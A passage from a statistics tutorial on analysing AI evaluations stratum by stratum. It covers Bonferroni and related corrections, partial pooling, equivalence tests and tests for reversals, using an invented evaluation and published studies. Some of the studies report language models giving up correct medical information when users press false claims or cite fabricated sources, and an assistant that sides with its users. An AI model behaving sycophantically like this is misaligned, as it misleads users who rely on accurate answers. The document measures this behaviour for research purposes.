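For 48 cells, the Bonferroni limit is p = 0.00104, which corresponds to 3.28 standard errors. A cell of 50 items therefore needs an observed effect of about 21 points to pass, compared with 12 points for a single test. Its true effect would have to be about 26 points to give it an 80% chance of passing. Detecting a 5-point effect in every cell would take about 65,000 items, compared with 30,000 without the correction.

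An exact test is even stricter. A typical cell has 10 items with differing verdicts. Even if all 10 favored the user, the p-value would be 0.002, still above the limit, so no result in such a cell could be significant after the correction. Holm starts from the same limit and helps little. Benjamini–Hochberg can help if many cells have real effects. If ten cells passed, the limit for the tenth would be 0.0104, which corresponds to about 16 points.

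### Correlated tests

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when tests tend to produce false positives together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Without correction, the six pairwise comparisons gave at least one false positive 19% of the time, compared with 26% for six independent tests. Bonferroni reduced the rate to 4.2%. In real data from six small models and 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three was not significant under another reasonable statistical model, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

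Methods based on the maximum statistic learn the correlation from the data. The Addis method described earlier is one of them. To test all 11 strata of the invented evaluation (four domains, three languages, two user types and two stakes levels), the evaluators would:

1. Calculate each stratum's effect divided by its standard error.
2. Choose a random half of the claims and swap the labels "user" and "third party" on their items, which is harmless if the labels make no difference. All translations of one claim get the same treatment, so that the items stay as correlated as they were.
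3. Recalculate the 11 standardized effects and record the one farthest from zero.
4. Repeat the swapping several thousand times, and accept any real effect that lies farther from zero than 95% of the recorded maxima.

Strictly, each claim should get its own coin toss, so the number swapped will vary around half. The method improves on Bonferroni when tests share items. A health question in Swahili counts toward both the health effect and the Swahili effect, so an unlucky batch of such questions affects two tests at once, and the maximum grows less than it would over 11 separate samples. For the 48 cells, which share no items, the limit would be almost the same as Bonferroni's. The Romano–Wolf procedure adds Holm's idea of removing a test once its effect is accepted and recalculating the limit for the rest.

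Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared eleven approaches by simulation to choose the defaults for evalstats, a software package for analyzing AI evaluations. Each simulation compared 3 to 20 conditions, such as models or prompts, on the same 15 to 1,000 items. Arawjo measured the family-wise error rate when all conditions were equally good, and power as the share of simulations in which the best condition differed significantly from every other:

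| Method | Error rate, pass/fail scores | Power, pass/fail scores | Error rate, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

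The methods that control the family-wise error rate differ in power by at most 2.3 points, so the choice among them matters much less than the sample size. Benjamini–Hochberg detects more real effects, but its low error rates here come from simulations with no real effects, where the false discovery rate it controls equals the family-wise error rate. When some effects are real, it allows more false positives than the other methods.

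Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items, and Shaffer's procedure for fewer items or when any condition has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome. On real pass/fail data with only ten items, Romano–Wolf's error rate rose to 7.8%. Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm by using the fact that if A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C. This helps evaluators who compare models or strata with one another, but not those who test 48 cells against zero, since any of those effects can be zero without the others. The cells also hold different items, whereas the simulated conditions shared the same items, so Arawjo's simulation results are a better guide to comparing several assistants within one stratum than to testing the cells.

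None of these methods corrects biased scores. Arawjo also ran ordinary tests on scores from real judge models, where a different judge scored each group and the groups did not truly differ. The tests found a false difference in 57% to 97% of cases on average, depending on the test.

### Which tests belong to the family

The broadest option is to put every reported test into one family. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained small models to resist user pressure. They applied Benjamini–Hochberg to all 166 tests they reported, because they regard the false discovery rate as a property of everything a paper reports. After the correction, 77 results remained significant. About four of those could be false, and the procedure doesn't show which. All 166 tests were one-sided and could detect only improvement. In one experiment, training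 made the model change its answers under pressure 24 points more often, and a one-sided test for improvement can't identify that as significant. For the same reason, evaluators who expect the assistant to side with its users still need two-sided tests, or they will miss the effect in coding.

A wide family can also make the correction too lenient, because each success raises the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the remaining tests. In the list of six p-values, 0.045 fails. If the evaluators added five tests that were certain to succeed, such as whether the assistant endorses true claims more often than false ones, 0.045 would rank tenth of 11 and pass. They should therefore keep such checks out of the family.

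At the other extreme, Abeliuk and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate only within each comparison of word use. Most disaggregated evaluations need something in between, and the invented one shows how much depends on the choice:

| Family | Bonferroni limit for a domain | Domains that pass |
|---|---|---|
| The four domains | 0.0125 | Health, money, coding |
| All 11 strata | 0.0045 | Health |
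| The four domains and 48 cells | 0.00096 | Health |

Treating each attribute's comparisons as a separate family suits an evaluation designed to answer separate questions about domains and languages. But if four families each have a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one across all four is up to 19%, and the report should state this.

The evaluators could also test in a hierarchy from attribute to cell. They give each domain a quarter of the 5%, so a domain passes if its p-value is below 0.0125. They test a domain's 12 cells only if the domain passes, and they divide its 1.25% equally among them, so each cell needs a p-value below 0.00104. The family-wise error rate stays at or below 5%. Money and coding now pass even though the plan includes the cells, but the cells do no better than under plain Bonferroni.

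The hierarchy can miss effects that cancel out within a domain. If half of a domain's cells had an effect of +15 and the other half −15, the domain's average would be zero, and the evaluators would probably never test the cells. They can avoid this by first testing each domain with a measure other than the average, such as the sum of its cells' squared standardized effects, which grows whether the effects are positive or negative.

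Evaluators have to name the family they choose in the preregistered plan. Suppose the plan listed all 11 strata, and the coding effect failed with a p-value of 0.006. If the evaluators then narrowed the family to domains, coding would pass. If they are free to pick the attribute with the most striking result, the risk of a false positive is again up to 19%, even if they correct properly within that attribute, because the correction doesn't account for the tests they looked at and set aside.

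### Does partial pooling make correction unnecessary?

The corrections above raise the threshold for calling an effect real but leave the estimates unchanged. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue for changing the estimates instead. They doubt that true effects are ever exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives in the usual sense than about claiming the wrong sign, or a far too large effect, because of a noisy estimate. Partial pooling reduces both risks by pulling the noisiest estimates toward the others.

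It also makes significant differences rarer. When a multilevel model pools two cells of equal size, the difference between them shrinks faster than its uncertainty does:

pooled z-score = raw z-score / √(1 + standard error² / spread²)

A z-score is a difference divided by the standard error of that difference. The right-hand side of the formula instead uses the standard error of one cell and the spread of the true effects. In the invented evaluation, each health cell has a standard error of 6.3 points. If the true spread is 4 points, a raw difference has to reach 3.7 standard errors before its pooled z-score reaches 1.96. If the spread is 8, the difference has to reach only 2.5. Bonferroni over the 66 possible pairs of health cells would require 3.4 in both cases. Pooling is therefore stricter than Bonferroni when the cells are alike and more lenient when they clearly differ.

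Gelman and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on coaching for a college entrance exam at eight schools. The true effects varied little compared with the standard errors. Ordinary tests of the 28 pairs of schools found at least one significant difference in 47% of 1,000 runs, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With a multilevel model, the figures were 5% and 89%. When the true effects varied twice as much, 86% of the significant differences from the ordinary tests had the right sign, compared with 96% from the multilevel model. But the multilevel model found fewer differences significant, 3% compared with 12% for the ordinary tests. The simulation drew the true effects from the same bell curve that the model assumes, which favors the model.

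Evidence from other researchers is mixed. According to *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes* (2024), a 2019 simulation by Bell and colleagues found that MAIHDA, the multilevel method compared with Addis earlier, gave fewer false positives than a regression with a separate term for every combination. But in the rounded data of Rahul and colleagues, MAIHDA gave at least one false positive in 97% of datasets. Rounding made this a hard test for every method, because it alone created about three detectable interactions among the 738 pairs in an average dataset.

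These results are compatible, because pooling makes each false claim less likely but doesn't keep the chance of at least one below a set limit. In the simulation of eight schools, 0.5% of the pooled comparisons were significant. If 738 independent comparisons each had a 0.5% chance of producing a false claim, the chance of at least one would be 98%. Evaluators who promise a family-wise error rate of 5% therefore still need a correction. Those who want reasonable estimates for all 48 cells can rely on pooling if they accept that it may hide an unusual cell.

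The argument also covers only effects that the model pools. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports no further correction, partly because its models included random effects for participants and conclusions. These effects pool estimates across participants and across conclusions, but they don't shrink a difference between two groups of people if the model treats that difference as fixed. Likewise, a model of the invented evaluation that pooled only the claims would not correct the comparison between English and Swahili.

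Gelman and colleagues themselves accept a classical correction in some cases. One published analysis found that very attractive parents had more daughters, with a p-value of 0.015. Gelman and colleagues counted about 20 comparisons the researcher could have made with the same data, which lowers the Bonferroni significance threshold to 0.0025. A correction made sense in this case because true differences in sex ratio are usually under one percentage point, so the assumption of no effect was almost right.

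### An audit in which nothing survived

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether a reversal that Lukk found between question formats in charitable aid also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. In Lukk's study, language models rated requests from Black applicants 0.090 points higher when they judged requests one at a time, but ranked Asian applicants 0.067 positions lower when they compared requests side by side.

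The study used 12 profiles per domain, each paired with 40 names that suggested a race and a gender. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked groups of four. The models always tied candidates with identical profiles, so the ranking results come from groups whose profiles also varied in quality. The study used 40,726 requests in total.

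The plan contained 36 contrasts, with four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and women with men) in each combination of three domains and three formats. None was significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Among the results with a published interval, the closest to significance was in lending, where models rated Black applicants 0.045 points higher than white applicants (95% interval 0.016 to 0.074). That interval implies a p-value of about 0.0025. The smallest p-value must be below 0.0014 in a family of 36, but 0.0042 would have been enough in a family of the 12 lending contrasts. The finding that no contrast was significant therefore depends on the choice of family, which Vohra and Ravikiran had fixed in advance.

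No correction for many comparisons protects against an unfair comparison. In a side test with reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to receive ratings 0.32 points lower than white applicants, a difference more than six standard errors from zero. A scheduling mistake had caused this by pairing the Black names with weaker applications. The difference disappeared when Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications.

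### Telling "no effect" from "could not tell"

A contrast can be non-significant after correction because there is no effect or because the test was too weak to detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran used three tools to tell these cases apart.

They first planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted 0.50 as 0.48 and a planted 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated 0.10 as 0.08 and 0.05 as 0.03, but the intervals around those two estimates included zero. The analysis can therefore detect the larger disparities, but this check doesn't show that it could detect one as small as the published 0.067.

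They also reported the smallest effect each test could detect. For rankings, it was 0.251 positions in hiring, 0.132 in lending and 0.232 in triage. With limits this high, a nonsignificant result provides almost no evidence about whether there is a penalty of 0.067.

The strongest tool is an equivalence test, which assumes an effect matters unless the data show it is negligible. Evaluators conclude that an effect is negligible only if its 90% interval lies entirely between minus and plus the equivalence margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure uses two one-sided 5% tests, one for each end. Vohra and Ravikiran used the two published effects as margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. All three rating results passed, including the one for lending, where the advantage for Black applicants may be real but is smaller than the published effect.

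The first hiring rankings failed the test, because their interval reached 0.174 positions. Vohra and Ravikiran then collected rankings of 600 more groups of candidates. The combined estimate was +0.008, and its 90% interval stayed within 0.052 of zero, so they could exclude a penalty of the published size. They disclose that they decided to collect more rankings after seeing the first result, though they set the margin before collecting them. The estimate compares Black with white applicants, while the margin comes from the penalty for Asian applicants, so the exclusion doesn't cover every group.

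They did not extend the other two domains. The standard error for rankings was 0.047 in lending and 0.083 in triage, so the 90% intervals extend 0.077 and 0.137 positions on each side of the estimates. Both distances exceed the margin of 0.067, so even an estimate of zero would have failed. If there is no effect, an 80% chance of passing would require about four times as many groups in lending and 13 times as many in triage. Until someone collects those groups, a penalty of the published size remains possible in both domains.

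The invented evaluation has the same problem in its cells. Suppose the company considers any effect under 5 points negligible. A domain's 90% interval extends 3 points on each side, so the evaluators could call its effect negligible if the estimate were within 2 points of zero. A cell's interval extends more than 10 points on each side, so they could not call its effect negligible whatever the estimate. When a cell of 50 items shows no significant effect, the evaluators should report that they could not tell whether the effect is negligible.

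## Testing whether an effect keeps the same direction

An effect can vary in size between strata, which statisticians call a quantitative interaction, or it can reverse direction, which they call a qualitative interaction. In the invented evaluation, the assistant favors its users by 4 to 6 points in health, law and money, so the effect varies only in size across those strata. If the effect in coding is truly negative, it reverses there. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives a medical example of a quantitative interaction in which the drug tamoxifen helps against early breast cancer whether or not the tumor has estrogen receptors, but helps more when it does.

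A reversal matters more to a developer because no single fix works in every stratum. Training the assistant to defer less to its users would help in health, but it would make the problem worse in coding, where the assistant is already harder on users than on third parties.

### Why counting signs misleads

The simplest check is to count how many strata have positive estimates and how many have negative ones. If all 48 cells had a true effect of +5 points, and each estimate had a standard error of 6.3 points, each estimate would have about a 21% chance of falling below zero, so about 10 cells would show a negative effect. An evaluator who counted signs would wrongly report that the assistant is harder on its users in about a fifth of all situations.

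Counting minus signs is no more reliable when a reversal exists. If each cell's true effect equaled its domain's, the evaluators should expect about 17 minus signs, 8 of them in health, law and money, and a plus in two or three of the 12 coding cells.

Keeping only the significant cells helps, but less than one might expect. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend calculating how often a significant estimate would have the wrong sign, which they call a Type S error, and by how much it would overstate the effect. The calculation needs an assumed true effect, which should come from outside the data. For the invented evaluation it gives:

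| Result | Assumed true effect (points) | Chance of a significant estimate | Significant estimates with the wrong sign | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One domain | +5 | 79% | almost none | 1.1 times |
| One cell | +5 | 12% | 2% | 3 times |
| One cell | +2 | 6% | 18% | 7 times |
| One cell | +1 | 5% | 32% | 15 times |

If the true effect in a cell is only 1 point, a significant result will have the correct sign not much more than half the time.

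*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that Type S and Type M errors are less useful than they seem. Type S errors address the objection that no effect is ever exactly zero, but the article considers it more coherent to test whether an effect exceeds a minimum size, which is stricter than testing its direction. If the company regards effects under 5 points as negligible, an estimate of −5 points lets the evaluators show that the coding effect is negative, but not that it is larger than 5 points.

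### The probability that a stated direction is wrong

Once evaluators have results, they can calculate the local false sign rate for each cell (Stephens, 2016, *False discovery rates*). This is the probability that the effect does not have the sign that looks more likely, given the data and a model of how true effects are distributed. If evaluators state a direction only for cells where this rate is below 5%, they should expect fewer than 5% of the stated directions to be wrong.

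The high-stakes health cell for Swahili-speaking laypeople had a raw estimate of −9 points and a pooled estimate of +1.7. There was a 31% chance that the true effect was negative (the local false sign rate), so the evaluators should not state a direction.

The rate depends on the assumed distribution of true effects. Stephens assumes a single peak at zero, whereas the pooled estimate assumed a peak at +6, the health average. With a bell curve centered on zero and a spread of 6 points, the same cell has an estimate of −4.3 and a 16% chance of being positive, so the more likely direction switches from positive to negative on the same data.

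Pooling also tends to hide reversals in this rate. Under the health model, a cell is confidently classed as positive if its raw estimate is above about +4.5, but as negative only if it is below about −34. Evaluators looking for reversals should report the rate under both models.

### Does the direction reverse somewhere?

Gail and Simon published the standard test for a reversal in 1985. Its null hypothesis is that no stratum's effect is negative or that no stratum's effect is positive. Evaluators divide each effect by its standard error, square the result, and add up the squares separately for positive and negative estimates. With a standard error of 1.83 points in every domain (the unrounded figure for a variance of 0.20), the sums are:

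positive side: (6/1.83)² + (4/1.83)² + (5/1.83)² = 10.8 + 4.8 + 7.5 = 23.1

negative side: (−5/1.83)² = 7.5

The test statistic is the smaller sum, 7.5. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2020) explains it as the shortest distance from the estimates to a set of effects without a reversal. The reversal disappears if the coding effect moves up to zero, a distance of 7.5, or if the other three effects move down to zero, a distance of 23.1.

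To find the p-value, suppose that one domain has a huge positive effect and the other three have none. This is the case without a reversal in which a false alarm is most likely. Each of the three zero effects has an even chance of producing a negative estimate, so one of them does so with probability 3/8, two with probability 3/8 and all three with probability 1/8. The sum of h such squares follows a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom. The formula in SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, part of the manual for a statistics program, combines these cases:

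p = 3/8 × 0.006 + 3/8 × 0.024 + 1/8 × 0.058 ≈ 0.018

The critical value for four groups at the 5% level is 5.43. Since 7.5 is larger, the evaluators can conclude that the direction reverses.

In this example, the evaluators could have reached the same conclusion from the Holm correction, under which all four domain effects were significant, three positive and one negative. The Gail–Simon test is more useful when several strata have weak effects in the same direction. If health had an effect of +6 and the other three domains had effects of −3, none of the three would be significant alone, but their squared standardized effects would sum to 8.1. The evaluators could then say that a reversal exists but not where. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) proposes a second stage, run only if the test finds a reversal, that tries to determine the sign of each effect while still controlling the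 overall error rate.

The Gail–Simon test's main weakness is low power. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, consider a medical trial at ten centers, large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. If the treatment does harm at two centers, and the harm is as large as the average benefit, the test has at most a 35% chance of detecting the reversal. In one of their simulations with a true reversal, the ordinary test for differences between subgroups detected a difference 77% of the time, while the Gail–Simon test detected the reversal 4% of the time. They warn that researchers may take a failure to detect a reversal as proof that the variation is unimportant.

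Dividing the data finely makes this worse. With 48 cells, the critical value is about 37. If every cell had the true effect of its domain, the sum for the negative side would average only about 22, so a test on the cells would almost always miss the reversal that the test on the four domains finds.

Newer tests can be more sensitive. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) describes a method that ignores strata whose estimates point clearly away from the direction being tested, then adjusts the remaining p-values for this selection. With a cutoff of 0.5, the adjustment doubles them. In the invented evaluation, this method would lower the p-value from 0.018 to 0.006.

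The result can depend on the choice of test and scale. One of Gail and Simon's examples compared two treatments in four subgroups of patients. The differences in the share of patients free of disease after three years were +16.3, −11.4, −4.7 and −15.1 percentage points. Their test gives a p-value of 0.088 for these differences, while *Simultaneous directional inference* reports 0.040 for a newer test by Zhao and colleagues. When the effects are measured as relative hazards instead, the Gail–Simon p-value is about 0.03. The preregistered plan therefore has to name both the test and the scale.

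### A reversal in medical conversations

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested when language models abandon correct medical information for a user's false claim. They took 500 consumer health questions, generated a false claim for each, and had a physician check the claims. They then varied four features of the conversation:

- The user was a layperson, a medical student, a nurse or a physician.
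- The user cited no evidence, one fabricated article, or a fabricated expert consensus with guidelines.
- The false claim came in the opening message, or as a challenge after the model had answered correctly.
- The system prompt did or did not contain the correct answer.

Five open-weight models answered every question ten times in each of the 48 combinations, for a total of 1.2 million trials. The shares of responses that gave in were:

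| | No evidence | One fabricated source | Fabricated consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim in the opening message | 1.99% | 2.53% | 3.08% |
| Challenge after an answer | 8.69% | 6.63% | 5.67% |
| Pooled | 5.16% | 4.47% | 4.30% |

Fabricated evidence raises the rate by half in opening messages, but a reader who saw only the pooled row would conclude that it makes models slightly more careful. The pooled direction also depends on the mix of trials. If opening messages made up more than about 73% of them, the pooled effect of a fabricated consensus would be positive.

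The statistical case for a reversal looks overwhelming. The effect of a fabricated consensus is 28 standard errors above zero in opening messages and 44 below zero in challenges. But the statistical model behind these figures assumes that evidence has the same effect on every question and every model, which makes the standard errors too small. The results for individual models are less uniform:

| Model | Opening message, no evidence → consensus | Challenge, no evidence → consensus |
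|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.35% → 5.28% | 14.76% → 6.60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 3.50% → 5.36% | 16.05% → 12.02% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.09% → 3.88% | 7.91% → 7.90% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.21% → 0.13% | 4.54% → 1.96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82% → 0.76% | 0.65% → 0.14% |

Only Mistral and DeepSeek show the reversal clearly. Qwen2.5 did not change when challenged with a consensus, and it gave in more often (12.55% of the time) when challenged with a single fabricated article. The other two models rarely gave in to an opening message.

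Some of the fall could also come from the wording of the challenges rather than the added evidence. Without evidence, the user ended by asking whether the model was sure about its previous answer, which invites doubt, while with evidence the user asked it to reconsider. Ping and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that a model that has already answered the question may spend more of its reasoning examining a citation. They base this on the written reasoning of two models. When the user cited sources, these models spent 24.1% of their reasoning on the user's claim and evidence after a challenge, compared with 18.2% after an opening message. They note that this is only an association. An experiment that kept the closing question the same in all three evidence conditions would help to separate the two explanations.

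The effect of the user's role varied in size but not in direction. Relative to a layperson's challenge, a nurse's challenge multiplied the odds of the model giving in by 1.23, a medical student's by 2.19 and a physician's by 2.62. In opening messages, the multipliers were 1.18, 1.91 and 1.83.

The odds of failure varied more across questions than across models. In challenges, a question one standard deviation more vulnerable than average had about 16 times the odds of a failure, while a model one standard deviation more vulnerable had 5.6 times the odds. Models gave in on 16.6% of trials about epidemiology and risk factors and on 1.8% to 5.5% in the other four categories. An evaluator who tested only a few questions could easily get different results for the same model, depending on which questions they chose.

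### Is the effect positive in every stratum?

A company might want to claim that the assistant favors its users in every domain. The evaluators run a one-sided test in each of the four domains and make the claim only if all four results are significant at the 5% level.

Evaluators who claim a positive effect in all four domains only when each domain passes its own test at the 5% level need no further correction for running four tests. If the claim is false, at least one domain has an effect of zero or less. The evaluators can then make the claim only if that domain passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Extra tests call for a correction only when any one success would be enough for a claim, and here every test must pass.

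The p-value for the whole claim is the largest of the four, which is coding's 0.997. For a claim about only health, law and money, it would be 0.014, from law. But the evaluators could make that narrower claim with confidence only if they had excluded coding before seeing the results.

This method has less statistical power than a single test because every test must succeed. If the true effect were +5 in all four domains, each test would succeed 86% of the time, but all four would succeed only 55% of the time. To raise that 55% to 80%, the evaluators would need about 850 items per domain instead of 600. To have the same 80% chance across all 48 cells, they would need about 69,000 items in total.

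A weaker claim is that the effect is positive in at least three of the four domains. Evaluators can check it with a partial conjunction test. If the claim is false, at least two domains have effects of zero or less, so three domains can pass only if at least one of those two passes by mistake. With two chances for a mistake, the evaluators have to double the third-smallest p-value:

p = 2 × 0.014 ≈ 0.03

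They can therefore claim a positive effect in at least three domains, provided their plan named the number three.

### One direction in twelve languages

*BiasLab* is the clearest published case of a constant direction, with no reversal on any of its six workplace topics across twelve languages. The researchers gave ten models two opposite statements on each topic, such as that male managers are more effective than female ones and the reverse. They repeated each statement 30 times per language with varied instructions around it, which produced 43,200 responses. Average scores still differed between languages by up to 0.84 on a scale from −2 to +2.

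The agreement in direction is very unlikely to be chance, since twelve coin tosses all land the same way only about once in 2,048 tries. But the twelve languages share the same models and statements, so their results are not independent confirmations. Each topic also uses only one pair of statements. The results by language combine all ten models, which can hide an exception. On age, nine models leaned toward older workers, while MiMo V2 Flash scored +0.07 in the other direction, which was not significant.

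A shared direction can also be misread. On leadership, GPT-5.2 scored −2.00 for the statement that men are better managers and +0.98 for the statement that women are. *BiasLab* reverses the sign for the second statement, so the model strongly disagreed with the first and mildly disagreed with the second. Eight other models show the same pattern. *BiasLab* describes this pattern as partly endorsing the claim about women, which the scores do not support. GPT-5.2's average of −0.51 comes from the difference between "strongly disagree" and "disagree", and it would be close to zero if the scoring ignored the strength of disagreement.

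### Reversals that come from the benchmark

In the CONTEXTADAPT experiments, the sign of an effect depended on how the outcome was coded. It can also depend on what evaluators compare the outcome with. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or an offer of work abroad. The prompts represented users from ten countries. Two judge models scored each of the 840 responses from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted from the scores a benchmark for the country's values, taken from the World Values Survey.

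On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the benchmark, with a gap of −0.43. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-oriented society.

The benchmark scores could explain much of this reversal more simply. On four of the ten dilemmas, Japan's benchmark is 5.00, the most individualist score possible, so the gap can only be negative or zero. The advice to Japanese users averaged about 3.7, on the individualist side of the scale. On the other six dilemmas, the benchmark averages 3.5, so the gap might well be positive there. For Nigeria, the benchmark is 1.00 on two dilemmas, where the gap can't be negative. The stereotype may still be real, but the sign of the gap is weak evidence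 for it.

The audit contains another possible reversal, which does not depend on the benchmark. When the prompt named the user's country, writing it in the local language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 shifted in the same direction as Gemini, but not significantly. Converting the three p-values (0.017, 0.034 and 0.097) into standardized effects and summing their squares gives 5.7 on the negative side and 7.3 on the positive side. Both sums exceed 4.23, the critical value for three groups, so this would count as a reversal, with a p-value of about 0.02. That p-value is probably too low, because the same ten dilemmas recur in every country and nobody planned the test in advance.

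When the results are split by topic, too, only one dilemma had a clearly negative gap. When users asked whether to challenge a manager's decision, the advice was 0.26 points more deferential than the benchmark. One dilemma is too little evidence for a conclusion about workplaces in general, and Jeripity Venkata calls the topic-level findings suggestive.

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, report changes of direction in a different kind of task. They gave 15 open-weight models paired medical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese and asked whether each note contained an error. The notes in each pair differed in one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. Thirteen of the models judged both notes correctly in, on average, less than 25% of pairs, and random guessing on balanced data would be expected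 to reach 25%.

Many models tended to give both notes the same answer. Zhang and Beheshti classed a model as biased toward "error" if it flagged at least 60% of notes, and toward "no error" if it flagged fewer than 40%. Eight models changed category between test sets. Qwen 3-8B, for example, flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. However, 190 of the 295 Japanese notes contained an error, so a perfect model would have flagged 64% of them and been classed as biased. Language can't be the only cause of these changes, because Llama 3.1-70B flagged 50% of the notes in one English test set and 78% in the other.

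These categories describe levels, and a level can cross a threshold without any effect changing direction. On the same benchmark, the share of flagged notes fell from the English test set to the Chinese one for all 15 models, by 1 to 39 points.

The prompt also affected the direction of the bias. Seven of the 15 models moved from a bias toward "error" to a bias toward "no error" on at least one test set when they were instructed to prefer "no error" in ambiguous cases. This shift is less surprising than a reversal between equivalent wordings because it follows the instructions.

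### Will the direction hold in a new stratum?

Suppose the company wants to offer its assistant for tax questions, which the evaluators have not tested. The tests above concern only the domains in the evaluation. To predict the effect in a new one, the evaluators have to treat the four domains as a random sample of possible domains and calculate a prediction interval:

mean ± t × √(spread² + standard error of the mean²)

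The four effects average +2.5 points. Their variance is 25.7, and subtracting the sampling variance of 3.3 leaves a true standard deviation between domains of about 4.7 points. The standard error of the mean, including variation between domains, is 2.5 points. With four domains, the usual t value for a prediction interval is 4.30, so the 95% prediction interval for a new domain runs from −21 to +26. This is too wide to predict even the direction of the effect on tax questions.

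Adding more items in the same four domains would hardly narrow the interval. Adding more domains would narrow it, but even if the evaluators knew the mean and spread exactly, it would still run from about −7 to +12, because with that much spread the effect really is positive in some domains and negative in others.

Boos and colleagues express this as the interaction magnitude, the spread divided by the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, a value of 0.5 means 2% of strata have an effect opposite to the average, and a value of 1 means 16%. The value of 1.9 in the invented evaluation implies about 30%, but this figure is very rough because there are only four domains.

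Agreement among only a few strata is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the evaluators had tested only health, law and money. The effects in these domains differ by less than we would expect from chance, so the estimated spread would be zero. The usual formula would still give a wide interval, from −8 to +18, because three domains are too few to estimate the spread well. Using a smaller t value would narrow the interval to between +0.5 and +9.5, which would wrongly exclude the effect of −5 in coding.

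A similar calculation applies to the twelve languages in *BiasLab*. If the effect had the opposite direction in 22% of the world's languages, a random sample of twelve would still include none of them 5% of the time. *BiasLab* also chose its languages to cover a range of scripts across five families, not at random, and Swahili belongs to none of those families. The results make a reversal in Swahili less likely, but they don't replace a test in Swahili.

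Even a large effect can change direction in another study. In the experiment by Ping and colleagues, models gave in 2.8 times as often to a later challenge as to a claim in the opening message, and four of the five models showed the same direction. SycEval, an earlier study, used questions from the same medical collection but tested three closed models. It found more failures when the claim came in the opening message. Different models, prompts or definitions of failure could explain the disagreement. A company with a different model therefore can't assume the effect will go in either direction.

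Testing the new stratum directly is usually better than predicting its effect from the other strata. With only 100 paired tax questions, the 95% interval would extend about 9 points on each side of the estimate, compared with 23 points for the prediction from the other four domains.

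## Reporting results stratum by stratum

Readers of an evaluation did not see the evaluators choose the strata, discard invalid responses or decide which tests to correct. They can check a conclusion only if the evaluators publish the numbers behind it. For each stratum, these are:

- the number of items, and the number of distinct claims or sources behind them
- the signed effect, with a note on what a plus sign means
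- its 95% interval
- one of four verdicts

With an equivalence margin of 5 points, the verdicts follow these rules:

| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
| Positive | The effect is above zero and passes its test after the planned correction |
| Negative | The effect is below zero and passes its test after the planned correction |
| Negligible | The 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 points |
| Undetermined | None of the above |

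In a domain of 600 items, an estimate between 2 and about 3.6 points from zero is undetermined, because it is too large to dismiss but too small to show whether the true value is above or below zero.

An effect can also satisfy two rules at once. A very large test might give an interval of +0.5 to +1.5 points, making the effect both positive and negligible. The plan should state which verdict applies in that case. "Negligible" is the better choice because the company has already decided not to act on such small effects, and readers can still see the sign from the interval.

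For the evaluation as a whole, the evaluators add:

- the overall effect and the weights behind it
- the worst stratum, by a definition they fixed in advance
- the family of tests and the correction
- the judge model's reliability in each stratum
- the cells they merged, dropped or never tested, with reasons

### The table for the invented evaluation

The last column is the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

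| Domain | Items (distinct claims) | Share of use | Effect (points) | 95% interval | Verdict | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 600 (200) | 15% | +6 | +2.5 to +9.5 | Positive | 0.95, 0.96 |
| Law | 600 (200) | 10% | +4 | +0.4 to +7.6 | Positive | 0.93, 0.95 |
| Money | 600 (200) | 15% | +5 | +1.4 to +8.6 | Positive | 0.95, 0.96 |
| Coding | 600 (200) | 60% | −5 | −8.6 to −1.4 | Negative | 0.92, 0.97 |
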